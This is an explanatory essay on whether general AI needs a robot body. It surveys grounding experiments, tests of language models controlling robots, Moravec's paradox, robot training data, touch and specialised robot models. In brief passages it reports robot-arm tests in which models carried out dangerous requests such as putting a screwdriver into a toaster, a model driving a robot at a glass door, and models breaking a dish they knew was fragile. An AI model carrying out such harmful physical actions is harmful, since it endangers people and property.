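In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University published a model trained on recordings from one child. The child, a baby in Australia, had worn a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of six months and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of the child's waking life. Their network learned to match what adults said with what the camera was recording as they spoke. When given a word, such as "ball", and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

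Lake argued in the NYU debate that language models need sensory grounding, and this experiment shows how little data may be enough to begin it. The network started with no built-in knowledge of language and linked dozens of words to things in a child's home. Like the kitten in the basket, it could not act. But it benefited from the actions of the child wearing the camera, who chose where to look and what to pick up, and who often heard adults name the things she or he was attending to.

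The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. In 2024 the organisers added a section for models that also learn from images, but no entry beat the organisers' own example models. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sight explains how children learn language from so few words, because few teams entered and the methods were new.

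Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas tested the effect of data more directly. They found that images helped models learn the meanings of words, but almost only when the models had little text. This would explain why sight seems so important to a toddler but makes so little difference to a model trained on a large part of the web. Such a model can learn that bananas are curved, for example, from the thousands of sentences that imply it.

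### Helpful or required?

When a study finds that visual training raises a model's score, it shows that the training helps. To show that it is *required*, researchers would have to find an ability that models never gain without it, however much they train. One sign would be a gap between text-only and visually trained models that widens as the models grow, because the text-only models would be approaching a limit that the others could pass.

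There is no sign yet that text-only models are reaching a limit in language ability as a whole. In *More Than Seeing*, the scores of models with and without images rose together as the models grew, and the difference between them stayed small. For spatial reasoning, Wu and colleagues found that the benefit of images increased with model size. That doesn't show that text-only models have a ceiling, and the largest models in the study used only about three billion parameters at a time. But if text-only models have a limit that matters for desk work, spatial reasoning is a good place to look for it.

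Visual data could also become more important because, as Tong and colleagues point out, good text is running out while visual data is almost unlimited. If developers have already used most of the useful text, even a weak source of further improvement may be worth having. Improving models this way would probably take a great deal of video, because Tong and colleagues found that vision needs much more data than language does.

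Their work also bears on whether the data have to come from a robot. They tested how well their models could predict what a camera would see after a given movement, which is the sort of knowledge a moving body provides. Most of this ability came from general training on material such as ordinary video, and relatively little came from recordings made to teach it.

Researchers have hardly tested whether robot experience makes AI more general. A fair test would give two large models the same text and computing power, train one of them on a very large amount of robot experience as well, and then test both on law, programming and engineering design. Nobody has published such a comparison, and until recently the data for it did not exist. V-JEPA 2 used only 62 hours of robot experience. PaLM-E's losses in language ability almost vanished in its largest version, so benefits that are invisible in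 small models might also appear in large ones. The question is therefore still open, but supporters of the idea can't yet point to a model that robot experience has made better at anything except understanding and acting in physical space.

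## Can a model trained without a robot body control one?

Few researchers have tested how robot experience affects a model's desk work, but many have tested the reverse, especially in 2026, by connecting general models to robot arms, robot dogs and simulated humanoids. As far as outsiders can tell, these models had learned mainly from text, images, code and software tasks. If a model needed a body to understand the physical world, they should have been almost unable to control the robots.

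### Three ways to drive a robot

A robot moves when motors turn its joints, and software has to calculate many times a second how far and how hard each motor should turn. A general model can leave nearly all of this calculation to other software or do more of it itself.

The easiest job is to choose from ready-made skills. Engineers give the robot abilities such as "pick up the rag" and "go to the sink", each with its own program or small neural network, and the model picks the next one. Google's SayCan (2022) worked this way, as Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. If someone asked it to clean up a spill, the language model could work out that the robot needed a rag and that a placemat wouldn't do. SayCan gave each skill a score:

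score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill will succeed from here)

The language model supplied the first probability, and a network trained on robot experience supplied the second. Picking up a rag might be the right step, but it would score badly if no rag was within reach, so the robot would find one first.

A model can also write control code. It reads about the robot, writes a program that turns camera images into movements, and runs it. The program can react quickly even if the model is slow, because it doesn't need the model for each movement.

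Or the model can give gripper positions step by step. It looks at the camera images, names a point in space and an angle for the gripper, waits for the arm to get there, and looks again. An ordinary program works out how to bend the joints, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with two links of lengths a and b, the gripper's position is

x = a cos θ₁ + b cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = a sin θ₁ + b sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

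where θ₁ is the angle of the shoulder and θ₂ is the bend at the elbow. If both links are 30 cm long, a shoulder at 0° and an elbow at 90° put the gripper 30 cm out and 30 cm up. Inverse kinematics starts from x and y and finds the angles. The model therefore has to know where the hand should go, but not how the arm gets it there.

A model could also set the force of every motor directly. That is closest to what an animal's nervous system does, and general models are very bad at it.

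### What RT-2 took from the web

Google's RT-2 (2023) was the first well-known system to use knowledge from the web to control a robot's movements directly. Google's researchers took a network already trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on about 130,000 demonstrations in which people had steered robots through simple tasks. Unlike PaLM-E, which wrote plans for other programs to carry out, RT-2 also produced the movements.

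The researchers did this by treating movement as a kind of text. They divided the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps. A command was a short string of these numbers for how far the gripper should move, turn and close, and the network could output them just as it output words. They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Most specialised robot models now follow this design.

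RT-2 could pick up a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal, though no demonstration had taught it about extinction. On tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier Google model that learned from the same kind of demonstrations without the web training.

However, the researchers reported that the robot had not learned any new movements from the web. RT-2 could apply a movement to a new object, but only if people had demonstrated that kind of movement. It seemed to learn what to do from the web and how to move from the demonstrations. It was also slow. The largest version, which had 55 billion parameters and ran on four AI chips outside the robot, gave only one to three commands a second.

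If this division were permanent, a model that had never trained on robot demonstrations could plan what a robot arm should do but could not control it. By 2026 general models were good enough to test this.

### The robot dog

In August 2025 Anthropic asked eight of its staff, none of them roboticists, to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. It randomly split them into two teams of four and gave only one team access to its model Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the dog and reading its sensors. The other team found this so confusing that the organisers gave them a hint. Neither team got a dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

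Claude Opus 4.1, which had helped one of the teams, could not connect to the robot dog on its own. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran a second phase of *Project Fetch* with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361 minutes.

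These tasks were mostly programming. Opus 4.7 had to get pictures from the camera, read the laser sensor, track the dog's position and write a program to recognise the ball, while the manufacturer's software moved the legs. It did badly at moving the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control where the ball went. People who steered the dog by hand could nudge the ball gently, see it drift and correct the next push. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably have fetched the ball with more time and better supporting software, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did.

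*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the work a model can take over. Models from several companies controlled simulated robots at different levels, from setting the motors to supervising a VLA. The simulation paused while a model decided how to move a legged robot. Without the pause, the robot would have fallen over before the model replied, because balancing takes about 83 commands a second and the models could give at most 0.4.

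Even with the pause, no model got a humanoid with 29 joints to stand up from the floor, whether by setting the motors itself, writing a program to set them or training a separate network. The models did better with a robot dog, which is more stable. Several wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, though most needed more than one attempt.

The models also controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen by moving its gripper. Each model made 200 attempts at tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of its attempts, and several models never succeeded. Newer models usually got further before failing, reaching or touching the right object.

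Berman and colleagues then gave the models a small red cross that they could move around the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Without the cross, its plans had apparently been roughly right, and it had failed partly because it couldn't locate objects precisely.

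Models did much better when a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But on familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the models supervising it, because they changed or replaced movements that were right. On three new tasks, MolmoAct alone failed every time, while Mythos Preview solved a good share of them with its help. MolmoAct had learned its movements from robots, but it needed a general model to adapt them to new tasks.

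Every model failed to steer a real robot dog around one lap of the office using its camera. When the task was to find a table marked with a blue cross, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

### A penguin and a pat of butter

Smaller experiments on real robots had already shown both sensible behaviour and odd mistakes. In 2025 Andon Labs tested whether models could direct a robot vacuum cleaner to find a block of butter in an office and deliver it to the person who wanted it. The task needed almost no dexterity, yet the best model succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stressed-out AI-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown*.

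Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. After each picture, the model could drive the robot forwards or backwards for a chosen time, or turn it by a chosen angle. In the first task, it had to find a toy penguin and touch it, which it did in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it could not feel. In the second task, it had to knock the penguin over with the camera, which it did in two of five trials.

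In one trial, GPT-5.1 drove so far forward that the toy penguin was out of view. It inferred that the penguin must now be to its left and turned that way. Unlike the programs that Harnad criticised in 1990, GPT-5.1 seemed to take into account that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. But later in the same trial it lost the penguin again and drove towards another one it saw across the room.

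Spinelli and Martins suggest that this behaviour shows signs of a world model and challenges the view that this kind of intelligence needs a body. Ten trials are not much evidence, and they didn't compare GPT-5.1 with a simple program that turns until it sees a penguin and then drives forwards. But after hitting the toy, GPT-5.1 backed away to see whether it had fallen, which such a program probably would not have done.

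### Astra picks up a block

The results improved sharply with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Within days of its release, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave it a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was good. Williams writes that earlier language models usually gave high-level instructions to a robotics model, whereas Astra seemed able to choose the gripper's exact positions itself. By October, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) listed five technical reports on Astra's control of robots.

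Robocurve, a start-up, tests models on real robot arms. According to its profile at the investor Y Combinator, models that do well in simulation can do much worse on a real robot. In Robocurve's tests, a model receives camera images and outputs positions for the arms. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a puzzle piece in only 2 of 20. Both tasks involve picking up a small object and putting it down, but the puzzle piece has to be placed almost exactly, whereas the block can be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl.

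Another Robocurve test, designed to see whether models would refuse dangerous requests such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, also measured how often they completed the tasks they attempted. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97 and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, while MolmoAct2, a specialised VLA, completed 6 of 71. Neither of the two general models is sold as a robot controller. However, MolmoAct2 had also failed all 100 trials of an earlier Robocurve test, so it may have been a poor match for these arms and tasks. Specialised models usually do much better after training on demonstrations of the specific task.

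*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark from a group of universities, gives a fuller comparison. Its simulated part has 42 tasks in five categories: generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and "open" tasks. The open tasks require skills that appear in the benchmark's training data, but in different contexts. Astra was not trained on that data but still averaged 22.5%, about three percentage points more than DM0.5, the best publicly listed robot model (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026).

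Astra's lead came from the generalisation and open tasks. It did worse than DM0.5 on precision, memory and long tasks, and it failed completely at some tasks that specialised models often completed. It was good at tasks that required knowledge, such as choosing the right mahjong tile or arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra might have lost first place if the test had included a couple more tasks of the kind it does badly on. Both models failed more than three-quarters of the time, which is too often to be much use in a kitchen.

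Astra did better on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks that test recognition, the relations between objects, and multi-step procedures. It succeeded 57.1% of the time, and 69.2% with ten times the budget, while the best VLA listed scored 28.0% (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026)). The robot's instructions are given in words, which probably favours a language model.

### Time and money

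Astra is much slower than a specialised model. It pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, so it can't catch anything or do most jobs in which the scene changes during the pause. Physical Intelligence's π0, a VLA with about three billion parameters, can compute its next batch of movements in less than a tenth of a second on one consumer graphics card. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot that relied on it would stop if the internet connection failed.

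It can be expensive too. In another Robocurve experiment, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real arms. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives the results for two versions of the harness that connected the model to the arms:

| | Original harness | Modified harness |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
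| Average cost of running the model, per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The modified version let Astra change the speed of the arms and send several commands at once instead of waiting after each one. The model and its request limit were unchanged. The cost of $12.72 for about four minutes' work comes to roughly $190 an hour, far more than a person would charge to stand up bottles. A small VLA costs very little to run once it works, but someone must first steer the robot through the task, often hundreds of times, to produce the demonstrations it learns from. A general model could therefore be cheaper for a job that a robot does only once, and a specialised model for a job it does all day.

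The modified harness also doubled the number of successful attempts, so a model's success rate on a robot depends partly on the software built around the model.

### No laundry in the machine

On 25 November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. According to Laurente-Ticong, the models wrote and ran code to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could save notes. The scored attempts took place in rooms with a new layout and lighting.

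GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, scored 46.1. The scores include credit for unfinished work, and GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving any of the packages.

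No model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together placed five dishes in the rack. They were bad at grasping, and whenever one moved a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it was fragile.

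These results are from a simulator, which may make grasping harder or easier than it is on a real robot, but they are consistent with the results from real arms. The models could choose where to go and what to do there, but had far more trouble grasping objects.

### The order of events

Someone who thinks that AI must have a body before it can become general would expect bodily experience to come first and general ability later. In Astra's case, the order seems to have been the reverse:

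1. Astra could already do a wide range of difficult desk work, from research mathematics to engineering drawings, without having had a robot body.
2. People then connected it to robots, and it did many simple physical tasks, sometimes better than models that had trained on robots.
3. So neither that general ability nor this amount of physical skill required a body first.

Newer models have also been better at controlling robots. On Berman and colleagues' combined measure of robot control, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and the much newer Mythos Preview scored 0.389. Ilie and colleagues attribute Claude's progress with the robot dog to more general scaling, not to a concerted effort to improve its robotics. If physical skill came only from having a body, it would be unlikely to improve as companies made their models better at programming.

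The conclusion counts against the idea that a model must learn from a body before it can deal sensibly with physical things at all. It doesn't show that AGI never needs a body, because many people deny that Astra is AGI. Someone could accept all three statements and reply that what Astra still lacks will come only from a body. Astra, which needs minutes to stand up three bottles, is also still far from meeting Tan and Jaiswal's standard that an AI system must control a robot for an extended period in uncontrolled conditions.

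The first two statements are also open to challenge. Astra may have trained on robots, and other software may account for most of its success.

### Had Astra seen robots before?

OpenAI usually reveals little about how it builds its models, so it's unclear whether Astra trained on robot data. For GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI listed public web data, licensed data, and data from users and human trainers, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. These categories are broad enough to include a public collection of robot demonstrations. When OpenAI introduced Astra as the leader in fields such as computer use, software engineering and science, it didn't mention robotics. But it employs people to work on robots, so it could have added robot data without publicizing it. The same uncertainty applies to Spinelli and Martins's description of GPT-5.1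 as a model that had never trained in real or simulated environments.

Training gives models a lot of information about robots. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to write programs to control the arms of a simulated Unitree G1, but was given neither inverse kinematics nor the file that describes the robot. In 22 of 27 programs, it used the lengths of the arm's parts to five significant figures. These lengths matched an older public description of the robot and differed in two places from the simulator's version, so Claude must have learned them in training. It then used them to solve the equations for the joints itself.

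"Trained without a body" is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Claude relied on dimensions that the robot's designers had measured and written down. But Claude could use them without ever having moved an arm. GPT-6 Astra solved the same reaching task without any of these lengths. It wrote a program that found the coloured target in the picture from the robot's wrist and turned the shoulder in proportion to the target's distance from the centre of the picture. Both programs succeeded in all 100 test scenes.

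If OpenAI trained Astra on recordings from robots, the first statement would need correcting. The experiments would resemble RT-2 with a much better language model, and Astra's skill with a gripper might depend heavily on data from other robots. That still wouldn't show that its mathematics or programming came from the robot data, and Astra would have learned from recordings rather than from having its own body. The strongest evidence against the reversed order would be a drop in a model's general abilities when a company removed robot data from its training. No company has published such an experiment.

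### How much do the controllers do?

In most of these experiments, a general model handles only part of the robot's control. The robot dog had software for walking, the humanoid had a controller for balance, and Robocurve's arms held whatever position the model chose. When Berman and colleagues removed this help, the models could hardly move a humanoid.

Some of the systems that help a general model control a robot learned with simulated bodies. Engineers often train a walking controller by letting a simulated robot fall over many thousands of times. When a general model uses such a controller to walk a humanoid through a warehouse, part of the system has had a great deal of bodily experience, at least in simulation. The example therefore doesn't show that a system with no such experience can walk.

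This is less of a problem for the reversed-order argument, because that argument concerns where general ability comes from. A controller that keeps a robot upright contains no information about laundry or mahjong. If a small network can learn to balance separately and a general model can use it within minutes, the general model doesn't have to learn to balance before it becomes general, and companies could add the controller last.

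Models can also write some of the missing software. Codex, OpenAI's programming system, wrote the tools that cut the cost of standing up bottles. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra had to make a robot arm press a lift button and, without being asked, wrote a short program that used the camera to correct the arm's movements. These jobs are much easier than balancing a humanoid, and every model that tried to write or train a controller to stand one up failed.

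### What a body would teach

Slowness and clumsiness are the best evidence that models like Astra still lack something a body provides. They probably have different causes.

Astra is slow because it is a very large network running in a distant data centre, and because it often reasons at length before it acts. Training it in a robot body would not change that. Faster chips or a smaller model might make it faster, and so might having a general model plan while a small VLA moves the hand. Of the researchers Williams interviewed, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model could both plan and move the hand, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over all of robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes.

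Astra usually failed to fit a puzzle piece even though the task didn't require speed, so slowness doesn't explain the clumsiness. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), an agent based on Google's Gemini controlled a simulated arm on a moving base and completed 53 of 240 kitchen tasks. It moved objects from a cabinet to the counter in five of ten attempts but never from the counter into the cabinet. It also turned a microwave off in five of ten attempts but never turned one on. The model presumably knew how cabinets and microwaves work, but it failed when the hand had to enter a tight space or press on an appliance in just the right way.

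A missing sense of touch may not explain these models' difficulties. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes VLAs from Physical Intelligence that put a key into a lock and spread peanut butter without any force sensors. They learned by watching, through the robot's cameras, what happened when people steered it through the task. So touch is not essential even for some delicate work. The VLAs also had a lot of practice with the robot, which these models lacked, much as the kitten that rode in the basket lacked practice controlling its own movement. This supports a modest version of the argument for embodiment, that experience with a robot's body is a very good way to learn to use its hands.

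A model can get some of that experience in other forms. In the experiment with the lift button, a file describing the robot's shape and cameras cut the average time in simulation by 57.4%. Pictures from earlier successful attempts and records of how the arm had moved cut it by 68.6%. On a real robot, experience from the simulator cut the time by about half. Astra's network did not change in any of these trials, because it only read the records before it began. But pressing a button is easy, and there were only 12 trials on the real robot, so these results don't show whether reading about past attempts would also teach a model to fold a shirt.

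For forecasts of AGI that exclude physical work, clumsiness matters only if it comes from a misunderstanding that would also harm desk work. Astra's results suggest that it mostly doesn't. By OpenAI's account, the same model that usually failed to fit a puzzle piece did very well on the design benchmark BenchCAD, so it seems to have trouble aiming the piece rather than understanding its shape.

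## What holds humanoid robots back, and must the robot be humanoid?

General models can now choose sensible actions for a robot, but they often fail when its hand has to carry them out. If AGI required a capable humanoid, it would depend on better hands, more varied training data, parts that last for years, and a robot that can fall over without hurting anyone, though only some of these requirements concern intelligence.

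### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, for example, picking up a piece is harder than choosing a winning move.

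Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for so long that natural selection has made them extremely good at it, and it feels effortless to us. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he suggested that it seems difficult only because we are not yet good at it.

Moravec's account both strengthens and weakens the case for giving AI a body. He thought human reasoning works only because much older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. But the machines that prompted his paradox could play draughts without that knowledge.

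Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, states the evolutionary explanation more carefully. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for the three billion letters of the human genome to specify individually. Evolution must therefore have shaped how the brain learns more than what it knows. Today's AI systems have at least as much computing power as a brain and learn from much more data, so wherever people still do better, the brain probably has better ways of learning. Erdil expects to find these advantages in skills that are both very old and important for survival, such as sight and movement. Such skills also vary little between people, since nearly everyone walks well, while one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another.

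On this basis, he predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics, science and programming before it took over the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The prediction has held up well so far.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox describes a real pattern. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning brought a sudden breakthrough around 2012. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so he thinks it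 is false comfort to assume from the paradox that robots will improve slowly.

He is right that the paradox is not a law. A forecast of AGI needs only the narrower claim that AI has so far learned desk work faster than manual work, and the evidence for that is good. The best models do research mathematics but can hardly load a dishwasher. We can't infer from this how long the gap will last.

### A hundred thousand years of practice

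One likely reason for the gap is that robots have nothing like the web to learn from. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that goes into training a large vision-language model. A robot needs video paired with the commands that moved its motors. The largest reported collection held about one year's worth, which people produced by repeatedly steering robots through tasks.

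The estimate is rough. The Next Web's figure for reading an LLM's training text alone was four times as long. But taking 100,000 years as the target, the time a fleet of robots would need is

years needed = 100,000 ÷ (number of robots × fraction of the day each one records)

This assumes that a year of experience is 8,760 hours, that the robots never break down, and that no two robots record the same thing.

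| Useful recording per robot | 10,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day | 10 years | 1 year |
| 8 hours a day | 30 years | 3 years |
| 4 hours a day | 60 years | 6 years |

Fleets of this size are plausible, since Beijing's plan alone aims for about 10,000 robots in use by 2027. Getting varied data is harder. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. That is about seven seconds per package, and none of it teaches a robot to do laundry. A fleet can gather varied data only if its robots can already do varied work or if people guide them through it.

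Goldberg's solution is to start with robots that do one job well, using conventional engineering alongside machine learning, and let them collect data while they earn money. They could then move on to similar jobs, as Ambi's robots did when they went from sorting packages to stacking them.

Generalist, a robotics start-up, gets variety by recording people instead of robots. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes its "data hands", pincers that people wear while they work, which record images and movement. In November 2025 the company announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours of data, was adding 10,000 a week, and no longer considered robotics limited by data. By April 2026 it had more than half a million hours, or about 57 years of recordings.

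That is over fifty times as much as the collection Goldberg had described eight months earlier, but less than a thousandth of his target. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting the rest would take nearly 1,700 years. Generalist's claim can be true only if robots need far less data than LLMs do. They may well need less, since a four-year-old child has been awake for less than two years, and robot models can start with knowledge from the web, as RT-2 did. The 100,000-year figure measures how far robot data lag behind text and images, not how much experience a robot needs.

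### Could 10,000 robots outpace YouTube?

A Californian robotics executive told The Economist, in an article Hindustan Times republished, that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates video. This is probably wrong if the data is measured in hours. People upload about 30,000 hours of video to YouTube every hour, by TeamDay's figure, while 10,000 robots can record at most 10,000 hours in that time. Matching YouTube would take about 30,000 robots recording nonstop, or 90,000 working eight hours a day.

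The executive may have been counting something else. A robot with one camera on its head and one on each wrist produces three hours of video every hour, which would bring the fleet level with YouTube. Much of YouTube is also useless for teaching a robot to handle objects. If a tenth of the uploads were useful, the 10,000 robots would collect more than three times as much useful video as YouTube, even with one camera each. The robots would also record their own motor commands.

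Estimates of YouTube's size also differ. Goldberg puts the whole site at about 35,000 years of video. At TeamDay's rate, people would upload that much in about 14 months, but YouTube has existed since 2005, so at least one of the figures must be badly wrong. If Goldberg's is right, the average upload rate over the site's life has been less than 2,000 hours per hour, and the executive's claim is easily true.

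### Touch

Rodney Brooks thinks that most companies are collecting the wrong data, however much of it they have. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla for trying to teach robots to use their hands from video of people working, which leaves out what those people feel with their hands.

To show how much that matters, he describes two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she takes about four times as long. She fumbles and fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, although she can still see and feel forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including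 about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

Brooks's main argument is that machine learning has succeeded with speech, images and text, which people had long known how to record and send to someone else. Engineers process sound before speech recognisers learn from it, using methods that telephone companies developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image recognisers have a structure that copies part of an animal's visual system, and LLMs receive text in chunks that reflect how words are built. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording and sending touch, so engineers don't yet know what to record.

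The argument gives good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show that learning from video must fail. Brooks acknowledges that LLMs became fluent without the experience of the world that researchers had expected them to need, and robots may likewise succeed despite missing data. The woman with numb fingers had spent her life relying on touch, whereas a robot can learn from the start to rely on its cameras. Physical Intelligence's models put a key into a lock without force sensors.

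A reader raised the case of a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for many factory or nursing jobs. His best example is reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and pulling out the right object by feel. No amount of video from outside the bag would help, though a camera on the fingertip might. So far, it seems likely that robots can do a good deal of useful work without touch but will need it to replace people at every manual job.

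Robot hands and their touch sensors also have to be durable. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, says some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use. According to Brooks, jointed fingers are still too weak or wear out too soon for industrial work, so most robots use two parallel fingers that open and close, much as they did in the 1960s.

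### The blind gymnast

Robots can practise faster in a simulator, where thousands of copies can train at once. This works well for walking, flying and even backflips, but badly for hands. Goldberg explains that holding an object depends on tiny changes in friction and in the shape of soft materials, which engineers can't measure or model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

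The most spectacular videos of humanoids are poor evidence that the robots are useful. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that learned a routine in simulation can perform it perfectly until it meets a kerb or a small child that wasn't in the simulation, and then it falls over. Programmers can add random kerbs to the simulation, but they can't anticipate every situation. Some companies hope world models will generate more realistic surroundings, but these models also struggle with situations unlike their training data.

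### What specialised models can do

Generalist's GEN-0 is the best-known attempt to show that robot models improve predictably with data, as LLMs do. The company trained models on different amounts of data, then trained each one further on particular tasks and measured how well it predicted the next movement. The error L followed a power law,

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^α

where D is the amount of data, and D₀ and α are constants that depend on the task. Everything depends on α. If it were 0.5, four times as much data would halve the error, but if it were 0.1, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much. Small models with a billion parameters also stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Predicting a movement well is not the same as completing a task, but the company also found that models with more initial training did better on real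 robots.

In April 2026 Generalist released GEN-1, which learned first from recordings of people and then from about one hour of robot data per task. The company compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no initial training:

| Task | No initial training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

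This strongly supports the idea that a robot can learn most of what it needs by watching people and then practise briefly with its own body. But the company ran the test itself, on a few tasks it chose, and says that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it tried.

Physical Intelligence has concentrated on new tasks. Its *π0.7* (2026) claims "first signs" that the company's model can combine separately learned skills, for example by folding laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. The model is built on Google's open language model Gemma 3, with a smaller network that produces the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

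In one demonstration, a robot used an air fryer to cook a sweet potato. The researchers found only two relevant recordings in the training data. In one, a different robot pushed an air fryer shut, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle inside one. The robot made a passable attempt without help and succeeded when someone talked it through the steps, according to a report republished by BusinessGhana. Its success rate rose from 5% in an early experiment to 95% after the researchers spent half an hour improving their instructions.

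The jump to 95% shows that the robot already had the necessary movements, but also that a person did some of the thinking. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, says you can't simply ask the robot to make toast. The need for this help may be the easier half of the problem to fix, since general models are good at breaking a job into steps. It is harder to say how new the task was, because the model had seen many other doors, drawers and containers in addition to the two recordings.

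Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with its own earlier models, and its researchers acknowledge that robotics lacks standard tests. Other specialised models score much lower on independent benchmarks. The best one listed on RoboDojo succeeded about a fifth of the time, though on tasks designed to be difficult. Progress is easier to see in public competitions, where developers can't choose which attempts to show. In AIhub (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas describes the latest RoboCup, a robot football tournament with 55 humanoid teams. The robots now fall less often and can play without people following them around. They still lose to the tournament's human trustees, though less easily than before, and football is a poor test of how well robots use their hands.

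### Why 99% may not be enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 90% chance of finishing a ten-step job and a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job.

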